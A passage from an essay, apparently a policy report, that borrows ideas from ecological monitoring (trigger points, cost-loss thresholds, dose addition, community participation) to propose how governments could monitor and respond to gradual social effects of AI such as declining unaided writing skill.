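The criticism that monitoring can replace action predates the bat's extinction. *Monitoring for conservation* (Nichols and Williams, 2006) distinguishes targeted monitoring, which is designed around hypotheses about how a system will respond to management, from surveillance monitoring, which is designed without them. In a typical surveillance programme, ecologists wait for a statistically significant decline before they act or begin to study its cause.

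Nichols and Williams object that this wait can last years, and that the final test does not show which action to take. Studying the causes costs extra and may not produce a remedy. They also think a call for more data can be a way to avoid a hard decision, or even a deliberate delaying tactic.

Their example of good practice is the regulation of duck hunting in North America. Every spring, surveyors estimate the number of mallards and of ponds on the Canadian prairie, and officials then choose one of four packages of hunting rules. Four mathematical models predict the next year's mallard count. They differ in whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly replaces them, and in how strongly crowding reduces breeding. When the scheme began in 1995, each model had a weight of 0.25. The weights are updated each year according to how well the models predicted the count. If a count is twice as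 probable under one model as under each of the others, that model's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.2. Officials therefore set the rules every year without knowing which model is right, and learn from the outcome. An education ministry could revise its rules on AI in coursework in the same way.

Many problems have no yearly decision of this kind, and for these Martin and colleagues want recovery plans to include trigger points. A trigger point is a value of an indicator at which a stated action follows. People should set it before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone who would lose from the action has a reason to argue for a different value. The action also has to address the problem. The only official consequence of the pipistrelle's 80% decline was a new legal status.

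A question fixed in advance can still change later. In 2009, David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed "adaptive monitoring", in which researchers revise their questions and methods as they learn, provided they don't break the continuity of the long-term record.

### The case for looking without a question

Targeted monitoring can miss a problem that nobody has thought of. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, defend surveillance with the example of the Tasmanian devil. People in Tasmania had counted mammals by spotlight along roads every year since 1975, partly to track threatened species and help regulate hunting. When a contagious facial cancer appeared among the devils, researchers could use these counts to link the disease to a decline without having to start a new study while it spread.

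Reports from property owners revealed white-nose syndrome, a disease of North American bats, and routine bat counts then showed how bad it was. In both cases, surveillance mainly confirmed a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere. That is still valuable, because a new study could not have supplied data from earlier years.

Nichols and Williams are concerned with how to spend additional money, not with abolishing existing programmes, and they accept that surveillance has revealed unexpected declines, such as those of British farmland birds. Wintle and colleagues modelled this spending decision, using an imaginary threatened insect as an example. Good management would add 10 colonies, and an unforeseen disaster with a probability of 1% would destroy 100. With $100,000 to spend, targeted monitoring alone yields an average net gain of 7.0 colonies and surveillance alone yields 2.05. The best choice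 is to spend 57% on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. If the budget is less than about $70,000, all of it should go to targeted monitoring.

This invented example supports surveillance less than it seems to. By its figures, even spending the full budget on surveillance would give only a 5% chance of detecting the disaster, which is worth 0.05 colonies on average. The mixture does best mostly because, once extra spending on targeted monitoring has little effect, surveillance offers a second chance at the ordinary management benefit. A more probable or more destructive surprise would strengthen the case for surveillance.

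When monitoring the effects of AI, broad data collection makes the most sense where it is cheap and nobody can repeat it later, as with archives of dated texts. Expensive measurements, such as yearly skill tests, should inform a specific decision.

### How probable must the harm be?

Suppose a protective measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*. If nobody acts, the expected loss is the probability of harm, *p*, multiplied by *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

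p > C / L

If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, acting is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If the measure would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 10%.

Anyone who follows this rule will often act needlessly. Twenty measures that cost 1 each, taken when the probability of a loss is exactly 5%, cost 20 in total and prevent, on average, one loss of 20. The other 19 measures turn out to be unnecessary, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

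The 5% in a significance test, which is unrelated to the 5% in this example, is the risk of reporting a trend when there is only noise. It isn't the probability of harm, and it doesn't reflect the consequences of acting or failing to act. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that pupils' unaided writing is declining at a worrying rate, and that a few years of testing would have a 30% chance of detecting such a decline if it were happening.

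| Result of the test | Probability that the decline is real |
|---|---|
| Not significant | (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 7.6% |
| Significant | (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40% |

If a measure costs 5% of the loss, the ministry should take it even after the non-significant result, because 7.6% is above 5%. Even a significant result would not justify a measure that costs half the loss. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that avoiding false positives is the more appropriate aim in pure science, but not in research that affects people's welfare.

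### When waiting pays

The rule so far compares acting now with never acting. A ministry can also wait a year and decide with better data. Suppose that after a year it would know for certain whether the harm is real, and that if it is, the delay would add a loss *D*. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs *p* × (*C* + *D*) on average, because the ministry pays for the measure only if the harm is real. Acting now is therefore better only when

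p > C / (C + D)

If acting costs 1 and delay causes a loss of 2, the threshold rises from 5% to 33%, so the ministry should wait when the probability is 10%. But if half of the loss of 20 would become permanent within the year, *D* is 10, the threshold is 9%, and the ministry should act. If the whole loss would become permanent, waiting has no advantage and the threshold returns to 5%. The pipistrelle was in that position by January 2009.

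Waiting is also less useful if the data won't settle the question. A skill panel that needs almost seven years to detect a half-point decline will show little after one year. McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring does not always count*, advise conservationists to ask whether they have enough time to learn before the species is gone. Actions can be irreversible too. A university that closes a programming course because AI seems to have made it pointless may struggle to find teachers if it changes its mind, so it should require stronger evidence for closing the course than for a measure it can easily reverse.

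The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. The European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while those of inaction are less tangible and fall later. A school can price an extra supervised lesson, but nobody knows what it costs a country if a generation writes less well. It can help to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify acting. If the loss has a 10% probability, a €20 million measure that prevents it is worth taking only if the loss is above €200 million, and people can then argue about whether it is.

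### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) suggests that regulators tend to ignore correct warnings rather than waste money on wrong ones. Most of its case histories, and all of those in the 2001 volume that preceded it, are false negatives, in which people had warnings of a hazard and took no preventive action. The 2001 volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

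Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation. They accepted a case as a genuine false positive only if an authority had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 qualified. According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, about a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain. In other cases, no authority had acted on the alarm.

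One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, one died, and the virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a planned cost of $135 million. About 40 million people had the injection, the epidemic never came, and the campaign itself led to some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have amounted to a trigger point. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some other members thought that distribution would then take too long. Storage would have been the better choice as things turned out, but their worry was reasonable, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use.

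The evidence from Hansen and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that concern about false positives is no reasonable argument against precaution. The 88 cases are those that critics of regulation had chosen to write about, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary measures turn out to be needless. The definition also makes false positives hard to find, since researchers can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria for a "real" risk were so loose that even a nonexistent risk could meet them. The case histories in *Late lessons* are also a selection, of hazards that people ignored, so they can't show how many other warnings were false alarms.

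The review shows that many complaints of overregulation are weaker than they sound, but to estimate how often warnings are false, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known. Organisations that monitor AI could start one by recording each time an indicator reaches its trigger point, what they did, and whether the harm later proved real.

### Could existing law carry a trigger?

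Several laws and agreements already require AI companies to watch for problems or assess risks.

| Rule | What sets the duty in motion | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | A provider puts a high-risk system on the market | The provider collects data on its performance and checks that it still complies with the Act |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider reports to the authorities, usually within 15 days |
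| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Trigger points that the developer sets, such as an amount of computing used in training | The developer evaluates the model again |
| EU Digital Services Act | A yearly deadline | The largest platforms and search engines assess systemic risks and reduce them |
| US commitments of September 2026 | Fixed dates | Companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors |

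The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, are not yet fully in force. The European Parliament voted in June 2026 to amend the Act, a step that *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dismisses as buying time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that most providers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and some have until August 2028. Even then, a provider will mainly have to monitor its own system's performance, and a hiring program could work perfectly for ten years while its users lose the ability to judge applicants.

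General-purpose models come under separate rules, which the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health. The code comes closest to ecological practice because it has trigger points, but changes to a model or its use set these off, not changes in the population.

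The American commitments are voluntary and concern how AI companies run themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

None of these rules requires anyone to measure a gradual change in society and act when it reaches a stated level. The Digital Services Act would be the easiest to extend, since it already covers risks to mental and physical well-being, and the Commission can issue guidelines for companies on reducing particular risks. Guidelines could ask OpenAI to state in advance how much lonelier users with a feature would have to be than users without it before the company switched the feature off by default. This would work only if the law turns out to cover ordinary conversations with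 ChatGPT.

### A sample trigger

Because the threshold depends on the cost of acting, one indicator can have several trigger points. A small probability of harm could justify a larger sample or a study of causes, a higher one some extra practice without AI, and a higher one still a restriction on a product. A trigger of the middle kind might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Average score of 15-year-olds in a yearly supervised writing test without AI, at a fixed panel of 300 schools |
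| Threshold | A probability above 20% that the average has dropped by at least 3 points since 2027 |
| Responsible bodies | The national statistics office calculates and publishes the probability, and the education ministry acts |
| Action | From the next school year, half of all secondary schools, drawn by lot, give pupils a supervised hour of writing without AI every week for two years |
| If the ministry refuses | The minister explains the decision to parliament within 60 days |

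The 20% threshold comes from the cost-loss rule with invented prices. Suppose the lessons cost €20 million, a real decline would cost €200 million, and the lessons would prevent half of that loss. The threshold is then 20 / (0.5 × 200) = 0.2. If the measured change has a standard error of 1.5 points and the office relies on the test results alone, a measured drop of about 1.7 points would be enough to start the lessons. A conventional significance test would require a drop of about 3 points.

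Even if writing had not declined, the test would have a 12% chance of raising a false alarm in any one year, and a higher chance over several years. The ministry could reduce this risk by repeating the test at other schools before acting, though this would cause some delay. If one body does the calculation and another acts on it, a ministry will find it harder to avoid a bad result by changing the statistics. The duty to explain a refusal to act would have been useful in the pipistrelle's case, where officials never had to give their reasons.

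This trigger doesn't require proof that AI caused the decline, because extra practice may help whatever the cause. The schools are chosen at random, so the ministry will learn whether the practice helps. Restricting a particular chatbot would need a separate trigger that includes evidence of cause, like the evidence the Indian government had when it banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006.

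## Where the comparison with ecosystems fails

The sample trigger is based on the assumption that a real decline in pupils' unaided writing would cost a country €200 million. Some parents would put the loss at zero, reasoning that pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives. Nobody had to settle this kind of argument about peregrine eggs, because a shell that breaks in the nest is bad for the falcon by any standard.

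Unlike falcons, people also choose their exposure, change how they use AI and can object to being watched. Ecologists have faced milder forms of some of these difficulties, and their experience helps show which ones careful monitoring can overcome.

### When a lost skill is a fair exchange

Parents and teachers once worried about pocket calculators much as they now worry about chatbots. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, reviewed the research for English schools and found strong evidence that calculators do not in general harm pupils' arithmetic. When teachers build calculators into lessons on mental and written methods, pupils get better at calculating without them. The review still advises against daily use in primary school. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, so these findings are weak evidence about skills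 that schools stop teaching.

Satellite navigation may be a closer match, because drivers get little practice at finding their way once a device does it for them. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used satellite navigation for more hours had slightly weaker spatial memory on several measures, with correlations of about −0.2. When 13 of the drivers returned three years later, those who had used it most in the meantime had declined most on three of 11 measures.

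Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that the devices probably caused the decline, because heavier users had not rated their own sense of direction as worse. That argument is weak because self-ratings poorly predicted how people did in the mazes, and thirteen people is a very small sample. *How is GPS used?* lists several other studies that link reliance on navigation devices to weaker spatial ability. Lack of practice could explain this link, but so could a tendency for poor navigators to rely on the devices more.

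Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, looked for a benefit among 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Those who used satellite navigation drove about 6,900 miles a year and the others about 5,500. Frequent users did no worse on tests of orientation and memory, though they were less confident in their ability to navigate. The devices may not have led people to drive more, because people who drive a lot have more reason to get one. Still, a 75-year-old who can now visit a friend in an unfamiliar town may gladly accept a poorer mental map.

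Ecologists have long disputed what a healthy ecosystem is. *What Is a Healthy Ecosystem?* (Lackey, 2008) compares a malarial swamp with the rice paddy that could replace it, and argues that either could count as healthy, depending on what people want from the land. Going back to nature doesn't settle the matter, because for North America that could mean the state of the land in 1491, a thousand years ago, or before any humans arrived. In the earlier *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health* (2001), Lackey complains that scientists who call an ecosystem healthy often present their own preferences as findings. Jamieson also doubts that the term is useful in policy (*Ecosystem Health*, 1995). Norton is more comfortable with a term that both describes and evaluates, and compares conservation with medicine, which also serves a value (*Objectivity, Intrinsicality, and Sustainability*, 1995).

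Lackey's solution is to divide the work. Society chooses the goal, and scientists measure how far away it is. A monitor of AI could likewise publish both sides of an exchange and let others weigh them. Suppose a tool lowers people's scores without it by 6 points and raises their scores with it by 15. If they have the tool for a share *a* of their work, their average performance changes by

15*a* − 6(1 − *a*)

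This is positive when *a* is above 29%. The average is a poor guide if the remaining moments matter most, as they do for a pilot whose autopilot fails.

People disagree about what counts as harm in both ecosystems and AI use, though to different degrees. A difference in kind is that a person who loses something by using AI may also gain from it. DDT protected farmers' crops but harmed falcons, which got nothing in return. A driver who uses satellite navigation experiences both the loss and the benefit, which is a good reason to respect the driver's own verdict. But patients suffer when a doctor loses skill, and a pupil who never learned to write alone can't know what that skill would have been worth. A monitor should ask people what they value before they adopt a tool as well as afterwards, when their standards may have shifted.

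### A dose without a unit

Exposure to AI has no unit comparable to the milligrams of DDT that a chemist can measure in a kilogram of egg. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because a pupil may spend an hour with a chatbot copying ten answers or arguing about a single proof, and the developer may have replaced the model since the previous week. Without a unit, researchers can't check whether a larger dose has a larger effect, which is one of the better tests of whether one thing causes another.

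Ecologists have a similar problem with rivers, which contain mixtures. As *Leveraging Multiple Data Streams for Prioritization of Mixtures for Hazard Characterization* points out, just 20 chemicals can form more than a million combinations, so nobody can test them all. When chemicals act on the body in the same way, toxicologists can weight each one by its potency and add up the results:

total dose = *c*₁/*E*₁ + *c*₂/*E*₂ + …

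Here *c* is the concentration of a chemical in the water and *E* is the concentration at which that chemical alone would produce half of the maximum effect.

Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, tested this rule with five chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which manufacturers use in plastics. Male minnows exposed to such chemicals start to make a protein found in egg yolk. No chemical produced a detectable response on its own at a fifth of its half-effect concentration. The five doses together added up to 5 × 1/5 = 1, so the rule predicted half of the maximum effect, and the fish responded as predicted. Exposures that each seem harmless can therefore do harm together.

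Researchers who want to divide a loss among AI developers might follow the same rule and weight the hours people spend on each product by its harm per hour. But the effect of an hour also depends on how a person uses the product. The five chemicals all pushed the fish in the same direction, whereas an hour with a chatbot that gives hints may build a skill that an hour of copying answers erodes. Adding those two hours together would produce a meaningless total.

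Counting what the person does may work better. For a skill that fades through lack of practice, the dose could be the number of tasks a person hands to AI that they would otherwise have done alone. Suppose one pupil spends five hours with a chatbot and hands over 10 exercises, while another spends one hour and hands over 60. Counting hours would make the first pupil the heavier user, but the second has lost far more practice. Counting tasks would still make sense after the model changes. It would not work for other effects, such as borrowed vocabulary, where the number of AI-written words a person reads would be a better measure.

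*The Eco-Exposome Concept* describes a further limit of adding up potencies, which works only for chemicals that somebody has identified, measured and tested. Escher, Scholze and colleagues (2026), in *In Vitro Bioassay Evidence for Chemical Mixture Propagation from the Environment*, extracted chemicals from wastewater, rivers, fish, milk and human blood, and ran the extracts through 22 laboratory tests. They also mixed 24 of the chemicals they had identified, in the proportions they had found. Adding up potencies predicted the effects of these mixtures well, but the mixtures accounted for little of the full extracts' effects.

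Toxicologists can also test a poorly defined mixture as if it were a single chemical, as *Mixture Risk Assessment of Complex Real-Life Mixtures* explains. The equivalent for AI is a trial in which some schools use whatever AI they like and others use none. It would measure the combined effect without requiring a unit of dose, but only for that year's mixture of products and habits. The mixture in a river changes too, but bisphenol A will be as potent next year as it is now. An AI model with the same name may have different effects next year, because its developer can alter it without renaming it.

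The European Union has proposed a cruder remedy, lowering the limit for each chemical by a standard factor in case others are present. *The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability* objects that effects add up only under certain conditions. Regulators of AI couldn't copy the idea anyway, because nobody has established a safe level of chatbot use to lower.

Researchers can probably find a workable unit for a single effect with a known mechanism, so that case differs from chemistry only in degree. AI as a whole is fundamentally different because its effects have no mechanism in common.

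### People and models change each other

People choose to use AI, adapt to it and write texts that developers may use to train the next model, whereas falcons did not choose DDT and did nothing that altered the molecule. Ecologists do study some cases where influence runs both ways. Insects that survive a pesticide have resistant offspring, and farmers respond by spraying more or changing the chemical. But unlike insects, people can read the monitoring research and change their behavior in response. Authors drop the marker words that suggest AI use soon after somebody publishes a list of them.

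Influence in both directions makes it hard to guess whether AI will make people's writing more alike. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen work out what would happen under simple assumptions. They describe an author's style by how often the author uses each of a list of features, such as particular words or sentence patterns. Each time authors use a language model, their style moves some way towards a target:

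target = (1 − λ) × the author's preferred style + λ × the model's style

The number λ measures conformity, from 0 for an author who ignores the model's style to 1 for an author who adopts it completely. Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- Everyone uses the same model, and its style never changes.
- Everyone uses the same model, and the developer keeps retraining it on what users write.
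- Each person has a personal model that learns partly from that person's writing and partly from everybody's.

With an unchanging model, all authors end up at their targets. If everyone's λ is 0.5, the differences between authors are half as large as their own preferences would make them. Retraining a shared model moves the common style closer to what authors prefer, but if all of them conform equally, it leaves the differences between them just as small. Personal models preserve more. The differences are then multiplied by

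(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of the model's feedback that comes from its own user. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at two thirds, three quarters of the original difference remains instead of half. If ρ is 1, authors stay as different as they prefer to be.

In simulations of 100 authors, final diversity was three times as high when each author's personal model learned only from that author as when it learned only from the whole population. Shared assistance therefore doesn't have to erase diversity as long as people have their own preferences and give them some weight, though diversity does disappear if everyone conforms completely to one shared model.

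The calculation also shows why monitors have to measure diversity by comparing people's texts with each other rather than with their chatbots' output. A fully personal model ends up writing exactly like its user, so a comparison of users with their chatbots would find perfect agreement. A monitor might then conclude that AI had taken over people's style, even though they differed from each other as much as ever.

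Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose how much to conform (λ). Each author weighs the reward for writing in the standard style (*b*), the discomfort of giving up a personal style (*c*) and the value of standing out (θ). An author who conforms also reduces variety, which makes it harder for others to stand out. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality. If *b* is 3 and *c* and θ are both 1, each author chooses a λ of 2/3, though all of them would be better off at 1/2. If nobody cares about standing out (θ = 0), authors choose 3/4, which is also the best level for the group. Convergence is then a benefit because it makes texts easier to read. Researchers can use a text archive to detect that writing has become more alike, but not to find out how much people value being different.

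None of these numbers comes from real authors. The theory covers only the form of language, not ideas, and it ignores what people pick up from colleagues and books. It also assumes that each author's preferred style never changes, which may be its weakest point. If years of reading AI output changed what people like, the preferences that preserve diversity would converge. People who never use AI read that output too, which is one reason control groups are disappearing.

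### The cost of being watched

An ecologist can put another microphone in a wood without wronging the birds, but collecting more conversations or following pupils and employees more closely is surveillance. Someone who knows that a program scans chats may stop asking about debts or suicidal thoughts. An employee could lose a job if a record leaked.

Ecologists occasionally face the problem of privacy, since camera traps also photograph hikers. Studies of pollution in the human body are a closer comparison. Escher and colleagues pooled and tested blood from donors who had given written consent, so nothing about any one donor can be learned from their results, which are averages. But pooling also hides people who are unusually contaminated. Similarly, if a chatbot made 5% of its users 20 points lonelier and had no effect on the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 1 point.

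Proper consent is harder to obtain for monitoring AI use. Few people read the terms of service they accept, and an employee may not feel free to refuse a manager. Somebody who pastes a partner's messages into a chatbot can't consent on the partner's behalf. Asking for real consent also changes the sample, because people who hide their use of AI are probably the most likely to refuse.

Totals and averages can reveal information about individuals even when no individual data is published. Suppose a school reports that a class of 25 pupils averaged 60 points on a test, and that the 24 who use no special software averaged 60.5. Anyone can work out that the remaining pupil scored (25 × 60) − (24 × 60.5) = 48. Statistics offices therefore withhold figures for small groups or add random errors to them.

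Randomised response is a survey method that protects people's privacy even from the researcher. To learn how many employees pass off AI work as their own, the researcher has each one secretly toss a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes whatever the truth is. A yes doesn't incriminate anyone, because it may have come from the coin. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real rate is about 10 out of 50, or 20%. In this example, the survey needs six times as many people as a direct question would for the same precision.

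The comparison of costs and losses applies to monitoring as well as to protective measures. Suppose 2 million people would each pay €5 a year to keep a program from scanning their chats, a total of €10 million. If the scan had a 10% chance of leading to action that prevented a loss of €50 million, its expected benefit would be €5 million, and it would do more harm than good. Testing 7,500 volunteers might reveal the same problem with much less intrusion on privacy.

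Monitoring people differs in kind from monitoring ecosystems because it can harm the people it is meant to protect. Under constant observation, they might become a little more guarded each year, a change as gradual and diffuse as the harms the monitoring is meant to detect. Studying archives of published text and testing consenting people once a year raise far fewer objections than permanently scanning private conversations. Companies already hold those conversations, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to read them.

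### Who decides what to measure?

The environmental justice movement has long argued that people who live with pollution should have a say in how authorities assess it. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, apply this argument to audits of algorithms. They want auditors to consider more points of view and to publish neglected issues and alternatives instead of a single verdict. They also want people to be able to report harm and obtain redress, and auditors to study a system's effects in particular places, where local communities could develop their own tools. One of their examples is a licence written by Māori in New Zealand, which requires any benefit from their data to flow back to its source.

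According to Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, the impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the early 1970s considered the ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine how the pipeline would affect Inuit life, which was what worried Inuit leaders. Officials then used the statement to justify construction. Experts who monitor AI could make a similar mistake by measuring translators' vocabulary when the translators are more concerned about their pay.

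Involving communities is difficult. Data & Society, a research institute, warns that researchers tend to ask the same advocacy groups repeatedly, often without paying them. A few spokespeople may speak for a community whose members disagree, and somebody still has to decide which communities to invite. Rakova and Dobbe acknowledge the risk of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses consultation to make exploitation look legitimate. They offer auditors a framework of questions but have not tested it in an audit.

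A town next to a refinery can organise, but people who are slowly losing confidence in their own judgement as a side effect of AI are scattered and don't know each other. They may also not have noticed the change. Experts need advice from communities, but communities need measurements just as much, because they are likely to be better at saying what they value than at detecting its decline.

Ecologists haven't settled whose preferences should count either, so this is at most a difference of degree between ecosystems and AI. Lackey asks who should decide the future of an American national forest. If only the people most affected have a say, officials will manage it mainly for nearby residents. If all citizens count equally, voters in distant cities may control it.

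A monitoring programme for AI could pick a group of residents at random in each region, pay them for their time and childcare, and have them choose one indicator to add to a common national set. The statistics office would have to keep measuring that indicator for many years, even if a later group preferred another, because a new indicator would have no baseline. The group's choice should be binding, since officials could ignore advice and still claim to have consulted the public.
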